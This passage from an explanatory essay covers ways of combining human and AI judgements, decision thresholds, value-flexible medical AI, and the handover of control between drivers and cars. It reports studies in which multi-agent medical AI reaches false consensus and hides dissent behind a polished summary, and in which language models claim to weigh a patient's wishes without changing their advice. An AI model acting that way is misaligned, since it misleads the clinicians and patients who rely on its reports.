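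Peng and colleagues recommend such a record of joint performance when independence can't be assured. Their theorem also allows one judge to decide every case except those in which the other is completely certain. This is safe only if the certainty is justified. Being right 95% of the time on average is not enough, because the remaining errors may fall in the very cases where the two disagree.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that learns from such a record. In the study, 145 people sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs gave a probability for each category. In the model, each judge, whether a person or a program, has a hidden score for every category, and the model estimates how strongly two judges'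 scores correlate. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, but about 0.7 between two people or two programs.

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity differently from its usual meaning of beating the better of the two alone. For them, a person and a program must together beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. If the two judges' scores are equally noisy, a pair's strength r is given by

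r² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²),

where a and b measure how well each judge separates the right category from the wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation between them. The mixed pair has complementarity when its r is higher than that of either other pair.

Steyvers and colleagues based their predictions on correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of programs. At these correlations, a mixed pair does best only if the program's ability is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the program is weaker, a second person helps more, and if it is stronger, a second program helps more. This range widens as the correlation between person and program falls, but it is still limited when the correlation is zero.

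Confidence scores improved the results. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% when it did neither of these.

A simpler method may work as well. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) multiply each judge's answer by the judge's confidence and by a weight learned from past cases, then add up the results. This method beat the Bayesian model on the same kind of pictures, although leaving out confidence did not make it worse there. In another test, people and language models had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. Adding a person to any team of models improved its accuracy, even though the models were slightly better than people, but this benefit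 was not reliable without confidence scores.

Yáñez and colleagues chose models only a little better than people, because people might have nothing to add to a much better one. Their result therefore supports the method more than the idea that human judgement will remain useful in that task.

### Combining lists of diagnoses

Medical diagnosis is rarely a yes-or-no question, so a doctor writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible explanations. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested a way to merge such lists. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform and 40,762 differential diagnoses by physicians. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses in each case.

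The researchers first matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then scored one point if its source ranked it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. They multiplied this score by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

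Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. Dividing each weight by the rank gives pneumonia a score of 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and the clot 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so pneumonia leads. If a second physician with a weight of 1 also lists the clot first, the clot's score rises to 2.4 and it takes the lead.

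The five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician to a single model still gave better results than either alone, because each sometimes listed the correct diagnosis when the other missed it. The models missed it in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians in 55% to 65%. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

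Two judgements are easier to merge when there are many possible diagnoses than when the answer is yes or no, as it is for a mammogram. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so they reinforce each other. When there are many possible diagnoses, wrong answers often differ, while correct ones match, so their points add up. Zöller and colleagues found that when both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to rank the same wrong disease first.

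These gains are probably larger than they would be in a hospital. The platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of a merged list. The models are also old now, and newer ones would need new weights and might make fewer errors for physicians to correct. The finding most likely to last is that a source with lower overall accuracy can still supply correct answers that a more accurate one misses.

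### Disagreement between machines as an alarm

Disagreement between two AI systems can also be used to decide when to ask a person. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) proposes running a second AI system alongside the main one and calling a human supervisor whenever their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Unlike most methods of deferral, this doesn't require the main system to report its own uncertainty, so it can work with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

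They first tried it on 50,000 photographs, using two well-known image-recognition programs. The programs' top answers differed on 23.3% of the pictures. The main program's five best guesses missed the correct label on 8.0% of all the pictures. Sending the pictures on which the programs differed to a person would cut that error rate to 2.8%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pictures would cut it only to 6.2%. No person looked at the pictures, and the calculation assumes that the human is always right.

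The error rate, counting only the main program's top answer, fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. With a perfect human resolving every dispute, the only errors left are those the alarm can't catch, where both programs gave the same wrong answer. This happened on about one in seven of the pictures they agreed on.

For driving, the main system was the first version of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The second was a neural network trained on video from 420 hours of driving with Autopilot on. A program compared the two systems' steering angles over one second and used the difference to predict whether the driver or the car would end the automated steering within the next five seconds. The prediction was right 90.4% of the time.

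That figure is less impressive than it seems because Fridman and colleagues drew their test samples evenly from periods with and without a disengagement, while nearly every second on a real road is uneventful. If the alarm is wrong about 9.6% of the time in calm driving, it will sound for roughly 350 seconds of a calm hour. A disengagement is also only a rough sign of difficulty, since drivers take over for other reasons too. The researchers demonstrated the system in a car in evening traffic, with its warnings shown on a screen, but this can't establish whether drivers would respond in time or learn to ignore the warnings.

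### Consensus among AI agents

Some medical software now has several AI agents discuss a case. Typically, one language model plays a radiologist and another plays a surgeon. They comment on each other's opinions, and the software then writes a joint answer. A doctor who reads this answer may mistake it for the agreement of a team.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six such systems reached their answers to medical exam and image questions. They identified ten kinds of failure in records of earlier discussions, then used another AI program to look for them in 14,400 cases. Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.42% of cases. In 28.76%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned role rather than the facts of the case. In 5.11%, an incorrect majority prevailed over a correct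 minority. In one such case, an agent playing a radiologist correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a brain were enlarged, but the system adopted two other agents' view that they were normal.

The exact rates are uncertain. When medical experts checked 200 failures that the auditing program had reported, they rejected 48, so the program probably reports too many. Reliance on roles rose from 35% of first-round summaries to 69% of third-round ones. Discussion could be making the problem worse, but the cases that reach a third round are probably the most contentious. Even a rate of 5.11% matters, because a correct minority opinion is much of the reason for consulting several specialists.

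Repeated agreement among such agents adds little evidence, since they see each other's answers and may all run on the same model. Under a standard formula for averaging estimates, n equally good judges whose errors correlate at ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.7, about what Steyvers and colleagues found between image-recognition programs, five judges are worth 1.3 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that above about 1.4.

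Zhu and colleagues advise doctors to treat a unanimous answer from such a system as a hypothesis to check against the original scans and notes. They also want the software to show how the agents voted, the dissenting agents' arguments and any remaining contradictions. A doctor who sees only the polished summary can't tell whether the agents had any disagreement for her to settle.

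## Settling whose priorities set the threshold for action

Two parties can agree on the chance of danger and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a radiologist and her patient both accept that a shadow on a mammogram has a 5% chance of being cancer. The patient wants a biopsy now, while the radiologist would rather take another image in six months. They differ over how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy.

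### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the operating threshold. If the patient thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the radiologist thinks it is 10 times as bad, the radiologist's threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The shadow's 5% probability falls between the two, so the patient's priorities favor a biopsy and the radiologist's favor waiting. With F set at 1, the expected harm of the biopsy is 0.95 for both, while the expected harm of waiting is 2.5 by the patient's weighting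 and 0.5 by the radiologist's.

M covers only the harm that acting now would prevent. If the patient will have another image in six months anyway, the harm from a miss is that of a six-month delay, which may be much less than the harm from a cancer that nobody looks for again. Some disagreements about M are therefore about what happens next, which evidence can settle.

The formula also works backwards, so any threshold implies how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Radiologists grade breast images on a standard scale, BI-RADS. Findings with at most a 2% chance of cancer usually lead to early repeat imaging, and those above 2% often lead to a biopsy, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Using a 2% cut-off means treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anybody chose that figure. Raising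 the cut-off to 10% would reduce the ratio to 9. Wang and colleagues want stricter criteria for biopsies in the band between 2% and 10%. At one centre, 1,083 of 2,433 biopsied cases fell in this band, and about 8.8% of the 1,083 were cancer.

The choice between the "either" and "both" rules also depends on how someone weighs a missed cancer against unnecessary follow-up. In the previous section's example, with independent errors, a woman has a 2.4% chance of cancer if only the program flags her, 3.1% if only the radiologist does and 71% if both do. Someone with a 2% threshold would recall all three women, which is the "either" rule, while someone with a 9% threshold would recall only the third, which is the "both" rule. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton applies similar reasoning to biopsies. Removing a suspicious mole is a minor procedure, so the firm suggests doing it if either the doctor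 or the machine flags the mole as possible cancer. A breast biopsy is more painful and costly, so the firm favors a second look when a radiologist clears a mammogram that the machine flags as likely to show cancer.

### Who bears the cost of a medical error

Patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. Besides causing worry, a false alarm can discourage them from returning for screening. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of over 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear, but only 61% did after a false alarm that led to early repeat imaging. False alarms therefore raise the risk of future misses, since a woman who stays away may have a later cancer that nobody finds in time.

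A clinician has reasons to favour either more recalls or fewer. Patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over a needless recall, but every false alarm takes up the clinician's time, and staff who get too many alarms stop responding, as happened with the sepsis alert. A screening programme has to weigh the effects on all its patients, including those who wait longer because recalled women fill the clinic. Recall rates in the United States are about 10% to 12% per round, according to Wang and colleagues, while organised European programmes generally aim for about 3% to 7%. Differences in equipment and screening intervals may explain some of that gap, but the programmes also choose how readily to recall women.

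In a Japanese trial, for every 1,000 screens, adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers found from about 3 to 5 but also caused 37 more false-positive recalls, or roughly 20 for each extra cancer found. The patient who accepts 50 false alarms to avoid a miss would want the ultrasound, but the radiologist who accepts only 10 would not.

Hospitals and vendors also have financial interests. A hospital that charges for each test earns money from recalls, while one with a fixed budget has to absorb their cost. A vendor may prefer a low threshold because a missed cancer damages its reputation, while its customers pay for most of the false alarms. But a vendor that markets its product mainly as a way to reduce workload has a reason to set the threshold higher. A patient usually can't tell which of these interests shaped the setting.

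### Value-flexible medical AI

The problem becomes harder when software ranks treatments, because patients may care about survival, side effects, independence and time at home. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into recommended, possible and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid a harsh treatment therefore received a list ranked by someone else's priorities.

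McDougall objected that the ranking didn't reflect the individual patient's values, and that its presentation gave doctors and patients no reason to notice that it involved values at all. Discussing the patient's wishes afterwards was not enough, McDougall thought, because the patient would be reacting to a list already in order. McDougall instead proposed "value-flexible" systems, in which each patient's own goals determine the ranking from the start. This goes further than building in values that a community shares, since two patients with the same cancer could get different rankings.

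In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused machine learning with AI, underestimated how well machine learning could personalise medicine, and failed to separate advice from decisions. Di Nucci argued that Watson only supplied evidence and that the doctor and patient still decided together. Di Nucci added that including the patient's views in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

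The first objection matters little here, because a ranking by survival favors survival whatever the software is called. The second is largely consistent with McDougall's goal, since it rests on the prediction that such systems will be good at taking personal values into account. The distinction between advice and decisions is more important, but it would protect the patient better if Watson had supplied only the likely effects of each treatment, because ranking the treatments requires a judgement about which effects matter most. One way to address the worry about opacity would be to show the predicted effects separately and let the patient see how the ranking changes with her priorities.

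Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing such systems for value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids.

Language models can take a patient's wishes into account without special design, but early evidence suggests they don't do so reliably. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patient cases and added statements such as a preference for quality over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their recommendations moved by an average of about 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was, or 13% to 27% of the full range. When a preference clearly pointed towards more or less aggressive treatment, the recommendations moved the right way between 62.5% and 100%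 of the time, depending on the model.

Those shifts may be larger than they look. A model that starts at 2 on the scale can move only one point towards caution, and some preferences should barely affect the treatment of chest pain. The models also rated their own aggressiveness, and two cases are too few to show how any model generally behaves. The more useful finding is that a model's statement that it has considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes changed its advice.

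Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested for built-in priorities in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of 25 physicians chose the same option. But when 12 models answered each dilemma ten times, 11 of them gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent where the physicians were more divided.

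Most of the models had priorities within the range that Chandak and colleagues found among the physicians, but the danger comes from using one model at many hospitals. When physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, patients with different doctors get different advice and can seek a second opinion. Nearly all of those patients may get the same answer if every hospital uses the same model. Randomly varying the model's answers to match the split among doctors wouldn't help, because a patient needs advice that fits her own values.

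### Whose risk a car takes

A patient bears most of the harm if her cancer is missed, but the people who choose how a car drives can pass much of the risk to others. Suppose a car's software detects a cyclist who might swerve into its path. Using invented numbers, say that needless hard braking does 1 unit of harm to the occupants, and that hitting the cyclist does 10 units to the occupants and 200 to the cyclist. If only the occupants count, the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the cyclist counts equally, the threshold falls to 1/211, or about 0.5%. Sudden braking also endangers the driver behind. If that adds 4 units to the harm from needless braking, the threshold rises to 5/215, or about 2.3%.

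A robotaxi operator shares its passengers' interest in a quick, smooth ride, but it also has to worry about paying compensation and losing its permit. Traffic law overrides some of these calculations. A car must stop at a stop sign even if its software correctly estimates that the risk of driving on is close to zero.

Tesla's software conflicted with that rule. Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name, had profiles that let the car roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused. Many human drivers also roll through stops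 at empty junctions, but a company that programs the habit into thousands of cars is setting a policy for all of them.

Tesla later added a profile called "Mad Max", which it described as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information in October 2025 and said that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, Claims Journal (2025) reported. That statement makes the driver who picks the profile responsible for speeding, but it doesn't address whether Tesla, which decides what speeds and gaps the profile allows, should offer it. NHTSA does not seem to have made a decision on the profile itself since then.

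That same month, NHTSA opened a broader investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after learning of 58 incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). NHTSA said the most common types included running red lights and moving into an opposing lane. These may be different problems from speeding in a fast profile. A car may speed because of its settings even when it has detected everything correctly, but changing its priorities will not fix a failure to detect a red light.

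Speed is also an issue with Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that a petition accuses them of speeding through active school zones. The evidence is thin, with three videos and four incidents by NHTSA's count, and no crashes. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

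The European Union takes the opposite approach to speed. Since July 2024, its rules have required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which reads signs or maps and either warns a speeding driver or resists the accelerator. The system comes on every time the car starts, but the driver can switch it off or exceed the limit anyway, which is useful when the software misreads a sign. The driver has to act to depart from the default, whereas a driver who chooses a fast profile may then speed without deciding again. The override still leaves pedestrians exposed to a driver who is determined to speed.

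### Sharing risk among road users

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes software designed to account for the interests of everyone on the road. For each possible path, the program estimates the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision and the likely harm. It then chooses a path using five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

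These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the occupants a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 9, while another gives each of them a risk of 6. The first path has the lower total risk (10 rather than 12), but the second is more equal and better for whoever is worst off. The program makes the weight given to each principle explicit, but someone still has to choose those weights. The program also can't protect a cyclist the car hasn't detected.

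### Four ways to settle the threshold

A regulator can set one threshold for everybody. This protects people who have no say, such as the cyclist, and stops carmakers from competing for customers by shifting risk onto others. But buyers may dislike it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs.

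A fixed threshold also works against people with unusual needs. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) discussed imagined uses of AI, including stroke diagnosis and credit scoring, with 60 people in four countries. They developed the idea of "negotiability" from these discussions, meaning the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. A patient with good reasons to refuse a standard biopsy needs someone with the authority to make an exception.

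Letting users choose within limits suits medicine better than driving, because a patient who accepts a higher risk of a missed cancer bears most of that risk herself. Her choice still affects others if she asks for many extra tests in a clinic with a waiting list. Patients who are frightened or poorly informed may also end up with a setting that doesn't reflect what they want, so the default matters a lot. In driving, the limits have to protect people outside the car. A driver could reasonably choose a longer following distance than standard, but not a setting that breaks the speed limit.

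Publishing thresholds would help hospitals and patients notice priorities they would otherwise miss, though vendors and hospitals would lose some freedom to set those priorities quietly. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a project on responsible healthcare AI that has proposed labels showing whether a tool favors, for example, saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. For a program that flags mammograms, the label could read "treats one missed cancer as equal to 49 needless recalls".

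Labels for language models would be harder to write. One of Basu's models scored 4 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single score could mislead. The meaning of the values is also open to dispute. When Chandak and colleagues asked eight physicians to mark which values each option promoted or violated, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. A label also does little for people who can't choose the system, such as a patient whose hospital offers only one or a pedestrian sharing the road with the car.

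Renegotiating after an incident can correct a threshold that looked sensible in advance, and it gives outsiders a chance to object, as in the Austin school district's dispute with Waymo. But it comes too late for the people already hurt, and it can push thresholds too low, because a missed cancer or a crash gets far more attention than hundreds of needless recalls or sudden stops.

To avoid overreacting to a missed cancer, investigators need a record of both the estimated probability and the threshold at the time. If the program estimated a 0.1% chance of cancer when 5% of similar shadows are malignant, its estimates need fixing. If it correctly estimated a 1.9% chance and the threshold was 2%, the miss was an expected result of the threshold, since about one in fifty such cases will be cancer. Lowering the threshold might still be right, but the hospital should first work out how many more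 healthy women it would recall.

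## Passing control between a driver and a car

Once a carmaker has decided when a car should brake or swerve, it still has to work out how to divide control between the person and the software. Both can steer at the same time, the software can drive while the person supervises, or the software can drive alone until it signals the person to take over.

### Steering at the same time

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it. She can feel which way the software is steering, and the software can measure how hard she pushes back.

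The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

u = (1 − a) × human + a × machine.

Here u is the steering the car carries out, and a is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. On a shared wheel, a depends on how firmly the driver and the motor each hold it. Suppose both act like springs, each pulling the wheel towards a target angle, with stiffness H for the driver and M for the motor. The wheel settles where the pulls balance, so a = M / (H + M). If the driver's stiffness is three times the motor's, a is 0.25. The software in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) varies its own impedance, which is roughly this stiffness, so that control can pass smoothly between driver and car.

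Averaging works when the driver and the software steer in nearly the same direction, as they usually do when keeping to a lane. It can fail badly when an obstacle lies between two good paths. Suppose a box has fallen onto the road. The driver steers to pass 2 metres to the left of its centre, the software steers to pass 2 metres to the right, and the car must pass at least 1.5 metres from the centre to clear it. With equal weights, the car drives straight into the box. Other weights rarely help, because the car hits the box at any value of a between 0.125 and 0.875.

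This failure has appeared in simulations of a robot arm reaching for an object behind an obstacle. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), the arm sometimes hit the obstacle even when the simulated human's input was nearly ideal, because the human and the machine had chosen safe paths on opposite sides of it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) criticises linear blending because the software commits to a single best plan before averaging it with the person's input, which leaves it no other way to help.

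The remedy is to settle on the manoeuvre first, then blend only the steering needed to carry it out. If the software keeps both the left and right paths available, it can infer which one the driver is taking and help her follow it.

*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) applies this idea to lane changes. The system multiplies the driver's torque on the wheel by the car's sideways speed, and does the same with its own torque. The two products show whether the driver and the system are each pushing the car in the direction it is moving or resisting that movement. If the driver is moving into the next lane while the system resists, the system can switch its target to that lane. In tests, this made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping.

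If neither the driver nor the software gives way, one of them still has to prevail. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) simulates software that yields when the driver steers firmly enough and takes more control when her steering is too weak to avoid an obstacle. Firm steering shows that the driver is acting deliberately, but not that she is right. She may steer just as firmly after mistaking a shadow for a dog as after spotting a cyclist that the software missed.

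### Watching a car that rarely fails

With Level 2 assistance, the driver usually has nothing to do but watch, which Bainbridge argued people do badly. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research that supports her. This includes studies on real roads, which found that drivers handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually.

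Drivers pay less attention as a car becomes more reliable. Suppose a car needs its driver's help once every 5,000 kilometres, and she drives 50 kilometres a day. The car will need her help about once every 100 days, and on the other days she can look at her phone without consequence. She learns from experience that watching the road is unnecessary, even if she has read otherwise in the owner's manual.

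A better system can therefore make a car and its driver more dangerous together. If a car fails 100 times and an alert driver misses 2% of the failures, two go uncorrected. If engineers cut the failures to 10 but the driver now misses 40% of them, four go uncorrected. These numbers are invented, and a real improvement might easily outweigh the loss of attention, but engineers can't tell which effect is larger by measuring only the software's failures.

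The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) distinguishes drivers whose minds wander from those who deliberately do something else, such as the Tesla driver who was playing a game on his phone before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. Drivers paid to monitor a car can also fail to watch the road, as one did before a pedestrian was killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### How a car checks its driver

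The older method of driver monitoring measures torque on the steering wheel. It can detect a hand on the wheel, but the driver may still be reading. A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of attention, because software can estimate where her eyes and head are pointing.

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses such a camera. In the version that the NTSB examined, the software divides the driver's surroundings into zones and counts her as attentive only when she looks toward the windshield. If she looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If she still doesn't look up, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar signal, and finally brakes, either to 10 kilometres an hour or to a complete stop. But even a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer.

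That reset mattered in San Antonio, Texas, one night in February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour (120 km/h) and killed its driver. NTSB reconstructed where the Ford driver was looking during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---:|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
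| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He was probably checking directions to a charging station. He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, but the system recorded him as attentive with medium to high confidence, and neither he nor the car braked.

A stricter monitor would probably have caught this pattern. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects the best-rated ones to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. But he received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before it and went back to the screen after both, so another warning might not have changed much.

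The second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, exposed a different weakness. A Mach-E travelling at about 72 miles an hour through a 45-mile-an-hour work zone hit two stopped cars, killing both their drivers. Alcohol had impaired the Mach-E's driver. The monitor recorded her looking ahead for the last five seconds, but its one photograph showed a rectangular object in her hand at the top of the steering wheel, probably a phone. Investigators had a test driver hold a phone in that position in the same model. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking through the windshield.

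### Gaps in Ford's system

The cars' limits left these drivers as almost the only safeguard. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because at long range its sensors might mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 miles an hour, and both crashes happened between those two speeds. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention the cut-off. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect that system to detect a stopped vehicle with enough certainty to brake in conditions like these.

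Ford had a reasonable motive for the cut-off, which reduced false alarms. But it left the driver to spot every stationary car at speeds where she has the least time to react and may have her hands off the wheel.

In both cases, NTSB blamed the drivers' failure to respond and their overreliance on the automation. In March 2026 it recommended that Ford's monitors add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and time alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict how far the system can exceed the speed limit. NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but the regulator, NHTSA, can order a safety recall. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of BlueCruise in January 2025, and said that the system's trouble detecting stationary vehicles at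 highway speeds in the dark appeared to be a factor in the crashes and in several near misses.

Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That figure shows how widely people use the system, but judging its safety also requires a full count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. Levin reported in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next version will handle motorway interchanges and merges, still under supervision. Drivers will then have even less to do.

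### Tesla's record

For years, Tesla relied mainly on steering-wheel torque to check that drivers were paying attention. The NTSB repeatedly criticised this method. In every Level 2 crash it had investigated before the Ford cases, the agency found that drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on the automation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Crashes continued, and a few months later NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was good enough.

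A newer investigation is examining whether Full Self-Driving warns drivers when its cameras' visibility is poor. It began after crashes in fog and other low-visibility conditions in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control. In *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Condon (2026) reports that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2026 to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Drivers using a Level 2 system aren't entitled to expect a warning, but they may well rely on one if they have always received it before.

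People can also be wrong about who was driving. In June 2026, a Tesla going more than 70 miles an hour on a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the car's data, investigators might have blamed the software.

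The public often can't tell what happened in a crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly crashes in federal records in November, but those records are heavily redacted (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). "Engaged" means only that the system was reported to be on. It doesn't establish whether the system caused the crash or whether the driver had time to prevent it.

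Crash rates are also hard to compare between companies. Tesla accounted for 2,439, or about 85%, of the incidents that carmakers reported to NHTSA under its Level 2 rules between July 2021 and December 2025. But most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, whereas Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect these crashes. NTSB concluded that the database is probably incomplete. Tesla's 85% share therefore partly reflects how thoroughly it records crashes, and is weak evidence of how its crash rate compares with Ford's.

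### The takeover, step by step

A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road but must take back control when the car signals. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this should work for automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. It allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour, but a car that goes faster than 60 must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop as a fallback.

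The car must first check that the driver is available to take over. It must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it warns the driver, and if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops immediately, but the car can't stop the driver from reading a book. Within four seconds the request must become more urgent and include a physical warning, such as a tug of the seat belt. The car keeps driving throughout, though it may slow down.

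When a car signals the driver to take over, she has to notice the signal, look up, put down whatever she is holding and take the wheel. She also has to understand why the car is handing over control and what the surrounding traffic is doing before she can choose a sensible action and carry it out.

If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends with it stationary and its hazard lights flashing. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers about 361 metres in that time. Braking at the intended maximum of 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that held its speed until the manoeuvre began would travel more than half a kilometre between the request and stopping.

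When a car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation requires it to request that the driver take over while it still has room to stop before the event. Unexpected events don't allow such an early request. If the sensors first recognise a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour will reach it in 5.5 seconds. A Level 3 car can't rely on its driver to brake in such an emergency, so it must be able to stop by itself. This takes about 130 metres at 5 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that the regulation doesn't class as an emergency manoeuvre.

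The regulation also guards against bad takeovers. A car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, a protection that would have been relevant in Katy. When Level 3 switches off, the car must not automatically enter a mode that continues to steer or control its speed. Otherwise, a driver might think the car was still driving when she was now responsible for supervising it.

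### How long people take

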